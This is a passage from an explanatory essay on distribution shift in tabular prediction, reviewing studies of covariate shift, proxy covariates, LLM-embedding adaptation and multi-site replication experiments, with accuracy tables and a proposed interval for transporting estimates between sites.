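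They used eight of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, covering outcomes such as hospital readmission, diabetes, income and receipt of food stamps. To measure the change in Y given X, they estimated how much information about Y is gained by knowing which population a case comes from once X is known, which is zero under covariate shift on X. Their estimates were 0.37 for the school dataset and between 1.88 and 2.13 for the other seven, all significantly above zero.

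We should not take these numbers literally. The outcomes are all yes-or-no, and nothing can provide more than one bit of information about such an outcome, so seven of the eight estimates are impossibly high. The significance tests do not help, because they compare estimates from ten random subsets of the same data with zero, and an estimator that is always too high would pass. Even a correct positive value would show only that the distribution of Y given X had changed, not that a hidden common cause was responsible.

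Their accuracy figures are more useful. These are averages in the target, for nested sets of covariates:

| Method | Clear causes only | With arguable causes added | All covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

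The last three methods are designed specifically to perform well across populations, but none beat the boosted trees. Adding covariates that might be causes improved every method by 2 to 7 points. Adding the remaining covariates helped two methods and slightly harmed three. The table is good evidence against using only the few covariates that are certainly causes, but it provides little evidence that clearly non-causal covariates help.

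Using more covariates also made the boosted trees somewhat more stable, though most of the fall in accuracy remained. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 points between source and target with only the clear causes, and by 8.2 points with all covariates.

The clearest support for proxies comes from simulated data in which a hidden variable affects X, Y and the proxies, and adding proxies reduced both the prediction error and the change in the outcome relation. Reddy and colleagues also prove that informative covariates reduce this change, but they assume that the populations differ only in the distribution of the hidden variable, so the proof does not cover the earlier case of a diagnostic test that two hospitals run differently.

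### A few outcomes from the target

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one from a set of examples. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 methods, including one such model, TabPFN. It uses three census outcomes (income, change of address and public health insurance) and every pair of source and target among the 50 US states and one other area, which gives 7,650 comparisons.

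Their own method writes out each person's record as text, converts the text to numbers with a large language model, and trains a small neural network on the result. They hoped that the language model's general knowledge would make up for some missing covariates. Among comparisons where the best method led by more than one point, theirs came first in 85% for income and 78% for change of address, but only 45% for public insurance. After they adjusted the small network with 32 outcomes from the target, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%.

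The adjustment was most valuable where the outcome relation had changed most. For public insurance, it improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 worst of the 2,550 comparisons. (The unadjusted version also used 32 target outcomes, to choose the model's settings, so neither version suits a target where outcomes are unknown.)

These results are from 2024, and tabular models have developed since. But if m_T differs from m_S, a better model of the source does not help unless it also uses outcomes from the target or other information about the target. A language model may contain such information, for example about Puerto Rico's economy, but an analyst would find it hard to check whether the model uses it well.

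### Experiments repeated at many sites

In some social science projects, many laboratories run the same experiment on different groups of people. *Beyond Reweighting* uses two such projects, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Most of the hypotheses concern the average effect of a treatment, such as describing a choice as a gain or a loss. For every pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, the paper uses the full data from one site and only the covariates from the other to predict the second site's result. The covariates included age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

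Under covariate shift on X, adjusting for these covariates should be enough. The team computed intervals that would cover 95% of the target results if that assumption held, but they covered less than 95% in both projects. Coverage was sometimes even lower than for unadjusted intervals, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target result. The paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the variation in results between sites.

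The covariates could not explain the differences between sites, but they helped predict the size of the unexplained part. The team measured the covariate shift as the root mean square of the standardized differences in covariate means. They measured the change in the outcome relation as the error left after adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of what the covariates do not explain. For most pairs of sites, the change in the outcome relation was smaller than the covariate shift.

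This suggests a simple interval:

adjusted estimate ± (covariate shift) × (standard deviation not explained by X)

Suppose two uncorrelated covariates differ between sites by 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The covariate shift is then about 0.16. If the unexplained standard deviation of the outcome is 10 points, the interval extends 1.6 points on either side of the adjusted estimate. Intervals of this kind reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much shorter than intervals based on the worst case.

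*Beyond Reweighting* offers the explanation that many small accidents make some kinds of people more common at one site than at another. If the accidents do not favour any particular characteristic, recorded and unrecorded characteristics should shift by similar amounts. The outcome depends only partly on the unrecorded ones, so the outcome relation should usually change less than the recorded characteristics do. The model assumes that people with the same recorded and unrecorded characteristics respond to the treatment in the same way everywhere, which is a form of conditional stability. The data cannot confirm this assumption, because no site has data on the unrecorded characteristics.

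The method would not suit every target. If two sites recruited people with the same mix of recorded covariates, the measured shift would be zero, but the unrecorded characteristics could still differ, a limitation noted in the paper. For our patients, the fall from 28% to 13% is 0.33 standard deviations. The interval would allow for a change of that size in every group only if the recorded covariates also differed by about a third of a standard deviation. The team found that the bound held in a third project, whose organisers deliberately chose diverse groups of participants, though the intervals there were wider than necessary.

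These results also concern average effects at a site, not predictions for particular groups.

### A missing covariate or a different outcome process

Liu and colleagues suspect that Y given X changes so often in tabular data because the tables lack important covariates. A change in the outcome process itself would look the same in their benchmark. For example, taxi rides with the same recorded details may take longer in Bogotá because traffic, which the data do not record, is heavier there, or because the same amount of traffic causes longer delays. Conditional stability given traffic would hold in the first case and fail in the second.

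The distinction sometimes depends on how we describe the problem. US states have different rules about who can receive food stamps, and Reddy and colleagues give state economic policies as an example of a hidden common cause. If we treat the rules as the missing covariate A, conditional stability might hold, because people in the same circumstances and under the same rules would have the same chance of receiving food stamps. But everyone in a source state lives under that state's rules, so overlap fails, and no amount of data from that state can show what other rules would do. Education is a more useful covariate because it varies among people within West Virginia, so a model can learn there how employment varies with education.

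Adding a covariate may restore accuracy for the wrong reason. Suppose Californians with limited English tend to earn less than others with the same X. A model that learned this would predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, where most people speak mainly Spanish. Its predictions would be right more often than before, even if incomes there were lower because of the island's economy and not because of English. A better test, which the census data allow, would be to compare the outcomes of people in the two places who have the same X and the same English proficiency.

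That test cannot be run when A is not recorded in the target. The same variables are recorded for most of the populations in these studies because one survey or experimental protocol covers them all. A hospital system that does not record blood pH may also differ from the source in how it treats patients, so the outcome relation may change more between such populations than between US states.
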